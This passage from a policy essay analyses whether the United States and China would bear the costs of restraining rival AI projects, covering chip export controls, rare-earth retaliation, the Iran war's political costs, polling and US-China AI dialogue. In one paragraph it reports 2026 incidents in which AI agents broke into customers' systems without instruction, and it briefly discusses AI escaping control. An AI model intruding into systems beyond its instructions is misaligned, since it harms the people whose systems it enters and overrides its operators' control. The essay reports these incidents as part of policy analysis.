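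The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has a direct interest because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

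In hegemonic stability theory's terms, the United States looked like a fairly benevolent hegemon in October 2022, when it imposed losses on its own firms first. Since then it has behaved more like a coercive one, making others bear the losses. BIS's *News and Updates* records a $36 million penalty in June 2026 against Germany's Bosch for selling sensors and software from outside the United States to China's Huawei. In August 2025, BIS ended an exemption for foreign-owned chip factories in China, including those of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS said it would let the factories keep running but not expand or upgrade.

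Washington has also rewarded partners. In July 2026 BIS let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive AI chips in the country without a licence, under a deal that also commits the Emirates to invest in American data centres. The same announcement upgraded the country's general trade status, partly because it had supported the war against Iran. The Emirates, a frontline state that had suffered Iranian retaliation, thus got some compensation at no cost to American taxpayers, and American firms gained sales.

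### What China did in return

China first retaliated in May 2023, when it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, officially on security grounds. That summer it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American controls, it banned exports of both metals to the United States.

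Rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets, gave Beijing greater leverage because China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets. China was responding to American tariffs, so the production stoppages at Ford and Suzuki cannot be attributed solely to the chip controls.

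The link was closer that autumn, when BIS extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies on 29 September and China announced its broadest rare-earth controls yet in October. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), these covered five more elements and applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a kind of control that the United States had long used on chips. The two sides then backed down together. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the American rule, and China suspended its October measures but kept those from April.

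In November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports a similar extension for other minerals bound for the United States. These deadlines let Beijing renew the threat whenever Washington considers another restriction. The retaliation also hurts firms that had no part in the chip trade, such as carmakers in Japan and Europe, much as Iran's missiles hit states that had opposed the war.

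### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. DeepSeek, one of the best known, acknowledged in its report on a model released in December 2025 that the model had been trained with less computing power than the leading proprietary models and had narrower general knowledge as a result. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese firms have also smuggled American chips or rented them abroad, which they would probably not do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

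But SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls. That is around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Chinese models have also stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed an American model by 93 days, though the two figures measure different things.

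Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. American laboratories also have more money and started earlier, so the controls do not account for all of it. But comparisons of the best models may understate the controls' effect. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, as in the scenario of Hendrycks and his co-authors, would need far more chips than it takes to train one good model. The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by months and raised its cost, but they have not held it below any particular level.

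The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips and machines. In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the MATCH Act would speed this up (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML would profit if Congress accepted this argument, but China's behaviour supports it. AsiaOne reports that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because China, not the United States, had withheld approval for large-scale imports, to reduce its dependence on American technology.

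### A lead for America, not a limit for everyone

The chip controls never restricted AI development in the United States. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The January 2026 rule refers to the need to maintain America's "technological superiority". Its cap on shipments to China has the same purpose, since the cap rises whenever American customers buy more of the chip. A cap meant to keep AI below a dangerous level would limit China to a fixed amount of computing power. The controls may give a third state some protection from a Chinese AI project, but none from an American one.

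The joint-product model predicts that a state with this kind of motive will relax its policy when another private gain becomes more valuable, and the United States did so several times. When the administration let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. The administration suspended the affiliates rule as part of another truce, and its H200 decision followed a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. The government's own revenue probably mattered least, since $600 million a quarter is tiny next to a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year.

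American leaders evidently fear Chinese AI and will accept some losses to slow it, so private gain doesn't fully explain their policy. The government imposed multibillion-dollar losses on Nvidia in April 2025, and it tightened the rules on rented chips in November 2026, during the truce with China. But leaders have been much less willing to keep a restriction after China found an effective way to retaliate.

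Defenders of the relaxations reply that selling chips also serves security. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, and Huawei will have fewer customers to fund its development of better chips. Lutnick said in 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The United States could later threaten to cut off the supply, which it can't do if it has already banned sales.

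China's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it is unwilling to become dependent, which weakens this argument. Chips also give the seller little lasting leverage, because delivered chips keep working for years after the seller stops supplying new ones. ASML's machines need regular servicing, so a threat to withdraw it could give the seller leverage for longer, but the machines also help China make the chips that would end its dependence. Even if China became dependent, this would restrain Chinese AI only if Washington used its leverage for that purpose, and its conditions for the H200 did not limit how powerful an AI the buyer could build.

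## Whether American politics would keep paying

The chip controls cost Nvidia's shareholders money during a boom, and few American voters noticed. Voters felt the Iran war through fuel prices, and in November 2026 they ended Republican control of Congress. The war is therefore a harder test of how long American voters and politicians will accept the costs of enforcement.

### What the war cost Americans

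A Pentagon official told senators that the Iran war had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November, according to Xinhua's *Iran war bill reaches 48.3 bln USD* (2026). That is about $140 per American, or roughly 0.15% of annual national output. In a note for the Quincy Institute, which argues for less use of American force, Kosiak (2026) puts the Iraq War's most expensive year at $211 billion in 2026 prices, more than four times the Iran war's cost by that date.

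The first public estimate of the war's cost, in late April, was $25 billion. Analysts in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s $25 Billion Price Tag for Iran War May Miss Key Costs* (2026) considered that far too low. Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026) quotes a later estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on spending. The CBO put the cost at $38 billion by 1 August and expected each further month to add $2 billion or $3 billion, depending on how heavy the fighting was. The Pentagon's November figure implies about $3 billion a month since then. The naval blockade costs $32.5 million a day, roughly a third of that.

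These totals leave out damage to American bases, which could come to between $5 billion and $15 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Xinhua. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a Senate hearing that one attack, on the navy's headquarters in Bahrain, had done at least $400 million of damage, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). The CBO notes that host countries might pay for some of the repairs, which would shift still more of the war's cost to the Gulf.

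Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026) also reports that stocks of critical munitions are low and could take years to rebuild. This shortage would matter more than the expense to a president who wanted to threaten a larger rival.

American households paid mainly through higher prices. The CBO estimated that higher energy prices added 2.3 percentage points to second-quarter inflation, which ran at an annual rate of 5.3%. It expects inflation over the year to early 2027 to be half a point higher than it forecast in February, before the war. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year on consumption, so an extra half point adds roughly $100 billion, twice the Pentagon's bill. Some of that money went to American oil producers, so the country as a whole lost less than its drivers did. But drivers cast more votes than oil producers do, and diesel reached $6.39 a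 gallon in Iowa, a farm state.

### What Congress could do about it

In June both chambers of Congress voted to halt the war with Iran. The Senate voted 50 to 48 on 23 June, in what ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026) counts as its tenth attempt. Four Republicans supported the resolution, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026), but it was not binding. The White House said it had "no significance", as ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports.

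A day later the White House asked the same Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly to replenish the Pentagon (ABC News, *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war*, 2026). The arguments over money continued through July. Senate Democrats blocked the annual defence bill in protest at the war (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026). House Republicans narrowly advanced a $95 billion package for the war and other priorities (Associated Press, *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package*, 2026). In the same week the House also voted narrowly to stop the war, but the Senate rejected a similar resolution (Associated Press, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026).

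The Senate voted again on an Iran war powers measure on 24 September, six weeks before the elections, and it failed by 49 votes to 50. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026) reports that four Republicans voted for the measure and one Democrat voted against it. The war was very unpopular by then, but most senators still voted with their party.

Congress finds it hard to end a war against a president's wishes because it needs two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump vetoed binding resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, and Congress failed to override either veto. But the president can't get new money for a war unless Congress passes a bill. The Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and could refuse to pass one, although the Pentagon could keep fighting for some time on money it already has.

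American politics limits a president's ability to sustain action against a rival AI project more than the ability to start it. Sabotage or a single strike could be over before Congress voted. A lasting limit on Chinese AI would have to survive several elections, and Congress would have to keep funding it if it needed new money.

### How much the war hurt the Republicans

In a September CNN poll, 26% of voters approved of the administration's handling of Iran. The other 74% included people with no opinion and perhaps some who disapproved because they wanted a harder war. Trump's overall approval in Reuters/Ipsos polls was 32% in September and 31% in mid-October. In another October question, 76% of Americans, including 57% of Republicans, blamed Trump's policies for increasing inflation. Those policies included tariffs as well as the war.

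On 3 November the Democrats gained nine Senate seats and at least 45 in the House, and won the national House vote by about 14 percentage points. ABC News reported in November that the war and its economic effects contributed to the Republican losses. Voters were also angry about food and healthcare costs, the administration's deportations and, in some places, AI itself. About four in ten voters told the Associated Press that they had voted to express opposition to Trump, which could reflect any of these concerns.

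The 2018 midterms give a rough baseline. Trump was president then too, without a major new war or high inflation, and the Democrats won the House vote by 8.6 points. If only Trump's new policies and their results had changed since then, together they would account for the other five or six points, and the war for only part of that. This comparison of two elections is crude, but it suggests the Republicans would probably have lost the House even without the war. The war may have mattered more in close Senate races.

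Some Republican candidates thought the war was hurting them. In September Ashley Hinson, who was running for the Senate in Iowa, called for a swift end to it, although she had voted six times against limiting Trump's power to wage it. She said Iowans should not have to "foot the bill at the pump". But when someone had earlier asked Trump whether Americans' finances affected his thinking about a deal with Iran, he answered "not even a little bit", according to a letter from critics of the war (Office of Rep. Vasquez, 2026).

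A president may continue a war despite the political damage, but the next one will remember how it hurt the president's party in the election. President Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 partly because the Iraq War had damaged his credibility, and his party had lost Congress the year before. The Iran war could make later presidents similarly reluctant to attack an AI project, and a rival that expects this has less reason to believe an American threat.

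### Why voters turn against a costly war

Political scientists have argued for decades about what sustains support for military force. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller compared the wars in Korea and Vietnam and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. Support fell as much when casualties rose from 100 to 1,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000, so it was most sensitive to early losses.

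Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler studied public opinion during the Iraq War and concluded, in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009), that expectations of success mattered more. People who thought the United States would win were willing to accept further deaths, especially if they also thought the war was right. On this view, a government can rebuild support by making progress. But Mueller had argued in 2005 that a president could do little to win back support once casualties had eroded it.

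Other scholars emphasize the war's purpose. Bruce Jentleson's *The Pretty Prudent Public* (1992) found that Americans were readier to use force to restrain an aggressive state than to replace another country's government.

Casualties alone can't explain the Iran war's unpopularity, because American losses were tiny compared with those in Korea and Vietnam. Expectations of success are a better explanation, since Iran's government survived and fighting resumed after each ceasefire. Jentleson's finding also fits, because the administration began the war hoping to overthrow the government and later fought to reopen a strait that had been open before the war. But Mueller, Gelpi and his co-authors were mainly trying to explain tolerance for deaths, while the cost most Americans felt in 2026 was the price of fuel.

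These theories make different predictions about stopping an AI project:

- If casualties decide, voters should tolerate chip controls and covert sabotage for years, because few or no Americans would die. An open attack on a nuclear power could lose their support within days.
- If expected success decides, the government has an unusual problem, because success would look like nothing happening. Voters could not tell a project that sabotage had stopped from one that was never dangerous or had moved underground. That might help a government that wanted to declare victory after one strike, but it would make a campaign lasting years hard to defend.
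- If the purpose decides, much depends on whether voters see a Chinese data centre as a weapon aimed at them or as another country's industry.

Voters can't inspect a data centre, so they would have to take somebody's word for the threat. Adam Berinsky argued in *In Time of War* (2009) that most people know little about casualties or progress in a war and follow the leaders of the party they support. If leaders of both parties said that a Chinese project threatened the country's survival, many voters would probably believe them. If the leaders disagreed, voters would divide along party lines.

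Berinsky's account is probably the best guide to whether Americans would support an operation before it had cost them much, but it is a weaker guide to what happens afterwards. Republican leaders mostly defended Trump's record in 2026, yet a majority of Republicans still blamed his policies for inflation. Voters would weigh an AI threat that they know only from speeches against costs that they can see for themselves, such as the price of diesel.

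### What polls say about AI restraint

Most Americans say they want AI development restrained. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues treat this and similar surveys as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

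Opinion was similar in September 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

As reported, none of these poll questions mentioned a price or asked about forcing China to stop. People in the 64% gave the same answer but might disagree about almost any actual policy. One might want a treaty that binds everybody, another might want American companies to stop regardless of what China does, and a third might want to sabotage Chinese projects while American ones continue.

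A better test would ask, for example, whether people would support sabotaging a Chinese data centre if China might respond by cutting off power in American cities. Support would surely be lower than 64%, and the size of the drop would show how much the risk of retaliation matters. A better test would also ask some respondents about an attack with a 90% chance of success and others about one with a 30% chance. The difference between their answers would show how much expected success matters when the threat is an AI.

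Poll respondents are also concerned about what AI companies might do to society, and the best-known companies are American. They mostly fear ordinary misuse or a loss of control over AI, and those fears support limits at home rather than in China. American enforcement so far has aimed to keep a lead over China, which protects Americans from domination but would not prevent an accident in California. A politician could satisfy most of the 64% without giving anything up to restrain China.

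### What the parties want

President Trump opposes both limiting AI at home and cooperating on it abroad. On 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to other supposed hoaxes, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said he did not want to work with China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he again rejected governing AI jointly with Xi, saying it would hurt American companies.

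*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's. Some of the companies Trump wanted to protect also disagreed with him. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading firms to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta played down the danger.

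The administration's main response was a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. According to the accord, these steps might later become law. As reported, it sets no limit on how powerful the companies' AI may become.

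Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on the grounds that "we'll lose the race to China". The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, made the same objection to a halt by the United States alone. This argument against stopping first could equally be an argument for spending heavily to stop China too, after which America could slow down safely, but neither Johnson nor Trump drew that conclusion. Trump's confidence that the United States is "leading by a lot" also gives voters little reason to think a Chinese bid is close enough to justify sacrifices.

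Lawmakers in both parties have called for action on AI risks. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, and the Republican Ted Cruz hoped to resume them after the elections. The Democrats who take over in January owe their majorities largely to anger about prices and Trump. They have a reason to regulate AI companies, because supporters of both parties have opposed local data centres, but Trump can veto what they pass. They have much less reason to start a costly confrontation with China so soon after campaigning against a costly war with Iran.

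Trade denial is the most likely exception. Chip controls have long had supporters in both parties, they need little public money, and voters don't see their cost in everyday prices such as petrol. That last advantage would shrink if China responded by withholding rare earths long enough to raise car prices.

### Whether an AI disaster would change opinion

Public opinion can change quickly after an attack. Before 11 September 2001, almost nobody in American politics proposed invading Afghanistan. A month later, about nine in ten Americans approved of military action there. People who expect a similar change over AI can point to 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into customers' systems without being told to. KSL reports that these incidents led to demands for action from both parties. Within weeks, AI risk was a topic for a White House meeting.

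However, the incidents did not produce a law, and Trump called the wider fears a hoax. A disaster that killed many people would be much harder to dismiss, because voters would have seen the danger for themselves and would no longer need their party's leaders to tell them it was real.

But a disaster might not make Americans willing to make sacrifices to stop *China*. A foreign group carried out the 2001 attacks, and the government that sheltered its leader was an obvious target. If an American company lost control of its AI, voters would probably demand that the government shut down American projects. They might want China to stop as well, but Washington would be making that demand just after an American company had caused the harm. An accident in China, or a Chinese attack that used AI, would create much stronger support for enforcement, but Beijing would have good reason to conceal an accident.

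An accident would also have to come at the right time. A small one may not change anyone's mind, and one large enough to win broad support may leave little time to act or destroy some of the means of acting. Even then, the support might fade, as it did for the war in Afghanistan, which lasted twenty years and ended with the Taliban back in power.

AI that escapes control can fail on a small scale first, as the agents did in 2026, and voters learn something from each failure. Domination by a rival may come with no such warning, because a state close to decisive power would have good reason to look harmless until it had that power. American voters would then have to accept the burden of stopping a project they could not see, on their own government's word.

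## China's record in paying for international security

China's leaders do not have to win elections, so an expensive operation abroad would not threaten them the way the Iran war threatened the Republicans. They could probably keep paying to stop a rival's AI project for longer than an American president could. It is less clear whether they would choose to, because China has paid for some kinds of international security and refused to pay for others.

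### Money, troops and ships

In the early 2000s China paid about 1.5% of the United Nations' regular budget. It now pays almost as much as the United States.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of UN regular budget, 2025–27 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Share of UN peacekeeping budget, 2025–27 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Peacekeepers in the field, 2025 | About 1,800 | A few dozen |

The peacekeeping budget for the year to June 2026 was about $5.4 billion. China's share was roughly $1.3 billion, or about 0.5% of its official defence budget.

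A formula based mainly on national income sets these percentages, so China's bill rose as its economy grew, and the increase is weak evidence of generosity. But a government can still refuse to pay. The United States owed more than $2 billion in regular dues in early 2026, while China has generally paid in full, though sometimes late in the year.

China also sends more peacekeepers than the other four permanent members of the Security Council combined. Nepal, whose economy is about 1/400 the size of China's, sends about three times as many as China. The UN pays governments about $1,450 a month for each soldier, more than many poor countries pay their troops, so Nepal has a private gain that China lacks. China had a different private gain in South Sudan, where its state oil company had large investments and where it sent its first full infantry battalion in 2015. But it also kept troops in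 Mali for about ten years, where it had much smaller interests to protect.

China's longest naval mission began in December 2008, after Somali pirates attacked Chinese ships in the Gulf of Aden. China has kept a small group of warships there ever since. By the end of 2024 they had escorted more than 7,200 merchant ships, about half of them foreign, according to the official count. The mission also gave the navy experience far from home and a reason to open its first overseas base, in Djibouti in 2017. One of the warships helped when China evacuated some 35,000 of its citizens from Libya in 2011. The mission is close to a textbook joint product, since the patrols protect other countries' trade as well as China's.

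When the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, China joined neither the American nor the European mission to protect shipping, although its warships were already nearby. The Houthis had reportedly promised to spare Chinese vessels. Chinese exporters still paid more for freight as ships took the long route around Africa, but a patrol would have brought China less private gain than its patrols off Somalia had, and other countries were already protecting shipping.

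### North Korea's trade and Iran's oil

China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, so sanctions on North Korea can't work without Chinese cooperation. China voted for every round of UN sanctions between 2006 and 2017, and for a while it enforced the toughest ones. Its official imports from North Korea fell by 88% in 2018, to about $210 million.

China has since become much less strict about enforcing sanctions on North Korea. UN investigators reported that ships carrying banned North Korean coal were unloading in Chinese waters. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions, and in 2024 China abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

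The lost trade was tiny for an economy of China's size, so expense does not explain the change. China has more to fear from sanctions bringing down the government in Pyongyang, which could send refugees across the border and might bring American troops closer to it. In the earlier inequality, success is a benefit, but for China successful sanctions could create a new danger. The enforcement of 2017 and 2018 also came when President Trump was threatening war, which gave China a private reason to show that sanctions could replace an attack.

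China buys Iranian oil at a discount, which gives it a reason not to enforce sanctions on Iran. In 2025 China bought more than 80% of the oil that Iran shipped, about 1.4 million barrels a day, mostly through small private refineries. If the discount averaged $8 a barrel, Chinese buyers saved about $4 billion that year. These buyers were evading American sanctions, which China does not recognise. China also rejects the UN sanctions that European governments restored in September 2025.

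China had earlier helped to restrain Iran's nuclear programme by other means. It cut its purchases of Iranian oil by about a fifth in 2012, partly to protect its banks from American penalties. It was also a party to the 2015 nuclear agreement and helped lead a project, which required Iran's consent, to redesign a reactor at Arak so that it would produce less plutonium.

### The blocked strait

The Strait of Hormuz was a severe test of China's willingness to contribute to international security, because before the war China got about 5 million barrels of oil a day through it, more than any other country. In March 2026, Trump publicly asked China and several other importers to send warships to open the strait. China called for an end to the fighting but sent no warships to open the strait.

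Either a free rider or a government that had simply weighed the risks would do the same. Iran had missiles, drones and mines, which are far more dangerous to a frigate than pirates' rifles. The American navy was already there and had not managed to open the strait. China also had oil reserves estimated at over a billion barrels, enough to replace its supplies through Hormuz for about 200 days. Iran was still exporting its own oil, mostly to China, and letting through some ships with Chinese links. China therefore had little to gain from confronting Iran, even though the blockade could do it a lot of harm.

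On 7 April China and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by Bahrain, that encouraged states to coordinate the defence of merchant shipping. The veto is harder to explain as free riding, because a government that only wanted others to do the work would have abstained. China's representative objected to adopting such a text while the United States was threatening Iran.

China did help with diplomacy. It issued a peace proposal with Pakistan at the end of March, and Trump said after the April ceasefire that he believed China had persuaded Iran to negotiate. Outsiders can't easily tell how much pressure China put on Iran. China gave up little by mediating, though any ceasefire would have benefited every country that buys oil.

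### Free rider, selective provider or a supplier of other goods

In 2014 President Obama said the Chinese had been "free riders" for thirty years. The political scientist Joseph Nye drew a parallel with the 1930s in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017). The economist Charles Kindleberger had argued that the world economy then lacked a "stabilizer" because Britain could no longer pay to keep it open and the United States, which had overtaken Britain, would not. Nye feared that China might likewise grow strong enough to lead but leave others to pay. He did not think this was inevitable, and he counted China's support for UN peacekeeping as a good sign. He warned that American leaders who worried only about China being too strong might overlook the danger of it doing too little.

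In *The Kindleberger Trap or the Easterly Tragedy?* (2017), the Chinese economist Cai Fang challenged the idea that the world needs a dominant state to supply its public goods. The "Easterly tragedy" refers to the American economist William Easterly's criticism that rich countries spent vast sums on aid that did little for the poor. Cai thought China could contribute by sharing the gains and lessons of its development, without trying to become a new hegemon.

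This resembles Snidal's case against hegemonic stability theory, but it concerns development more than security, and railways and loans can't replace patrols. President Xi drew the same connection in 2014, when he told Mongolia's parliament that China's neighbours were welcome to take a free ride on its growth.

Other Chinese scholars want their government to do more. Wang Yizhou of Peking University has argued since 2011 for "creative involvement", in which China would take on more responsibility abroad while still respecting other states' sovereignty. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University goes further, arguing that a rising power needs allies and must protect them. China has not taken his advice, and its only formal defence commitment is its old treaty with North Korea.

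China's official doctrine supports the view that it rejects coercion on principle. Its Global Security Initiative of 2022 opposes sanctions that lack UN approval and calls for settling disputes by dialogue. Private gain alone does not explain why China has mostly sent forces where the UN and the local government agreed to them, as in South Sudan and off Somalia, but this principle does. However, China applies the principle selectively. Its rare-earth controls were coercive, and it has repeatedly cut trade with countries that offended it.

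The second reading, that China provides security where its own trade or citizens are at stake, fits the most cases. But China acts only when the opponent is also too weak to hurt it much, a condition that joint-product theory leaves out. Hormuz met only the first condition. Mali is an exception, and UN dues fall outside the pattern because China would lose standing by refusing to pay them. Principle seems to influence how China acts more than whether it acts.

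### China's proposals for AI

China has presented several plans for governing AI worldwide. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. A 13-point action plan published at the same time covered safety standards, data, energy use and help for developing countries. Neither the initiative nor the action plan limited how powerful an AI anyone could build or committed China to a sum of money.

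In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs invited all countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it described as a platform for "enhancing mutual trust, building consensus, and deepening cooperation". Representatives of around 80 countries and international organisations attended the meeting. Hosting such a body would cost China money, but a platform for building consensus is not an inspectorate, and funding offices in Shanghai is a much smaller commitment than accepting retaliation.

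Chinese leaders discuss loss of control over AI. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements, so its selection probably makes China seem keener than a full survey would. In the same speech, Xi asked for a "consensus-based" framework, and a state making an AI bid could withhold its consent.

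In September, China's foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But the UN can legally compel a state only through the Security Council, where the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, each have a veto and could block any binding measure against their own projects.

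Beijing also objects to smaller coalitions. In November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Beijing had an obvious interest in saying so, because such coalitions have so far worked against China. But a k-group that denied chips to a dangerous project would be the kind of circle she described.

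### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun treats this as a clear red line in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The newsletter aisafetychina describes a two-year gap in formal talks on AI risk after Geneva.

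The gap ended after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two sides agreed to a new dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed the agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Officials exchanged views on AI during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

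At the White House summit later that week, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. The White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Stan also quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

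An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Chinese networks, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. The channel would not help against a government that wanted to hide its project, unless failing to report had consequences. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what would happen if one of them failed to do so. It also reported, citing people involved on the Chinese side, that time had been short in September and that the details would wait for November.

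Bessent also said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next exchange as due in November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place or to have published rules for the incident channel.

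Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, at least by the American account, which Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only major operations. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

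The official Chinese account is vaguer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, report Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but do not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Earlier in the year, both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

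Even a clear promise of this kind would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how powerful it becomes. A government could have a human officer approve every attack and still gain decisive power from AI that designed its weapons and found its enemies' submarines. China therefore gives up very little by making the promise, as does the United States.

A more demanding agreement is difficult because each side suspects that measures proposed for everyone's benefit are meant to help the other. Chinese state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to preserve America's lead, while Trump called similar fears a conspiracy to help China.

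### Whose project China might pay to stop

China has given no public sign that it would sabotage or attack another state's AI project. But governments rarely announce such plans, so China's past behaviour is a better guide, and it suggests that whether China would act depends on the target.

A rival AI project run by a terrorist or criminal group would be the easiest for China to act against. Like the Somali pirates, the group would threaten China directly, have little power to retaliate and have no government to defend it. The United States would probably help.

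Beijing could also easily stop a Chinese firm. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, worth about $37 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. The wider crackdown that followed wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies. Beijing therefore seems willing to accept large economic losses to prevent a firm from becoming too independent. It would have much less reason to stop a firm whose AI served the state, since the project would then be China's own. Fear of losing control of the AI might change that, but no known case has tested this.

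**An American ally** might face economic pressure from China. In 2016, South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system. China complained that the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory. China then stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, which had provided the site. Chinese visits to South Korea roughly halved in 2017. Seoul kept the system but said it was not considering further deployments. If Japan or South Korea made an AI bid, China could similarly restrict rare-earth exports, at a modest cost to its own exporters. An open attack would be far more dangerous because the United States has promised to defend both countries.

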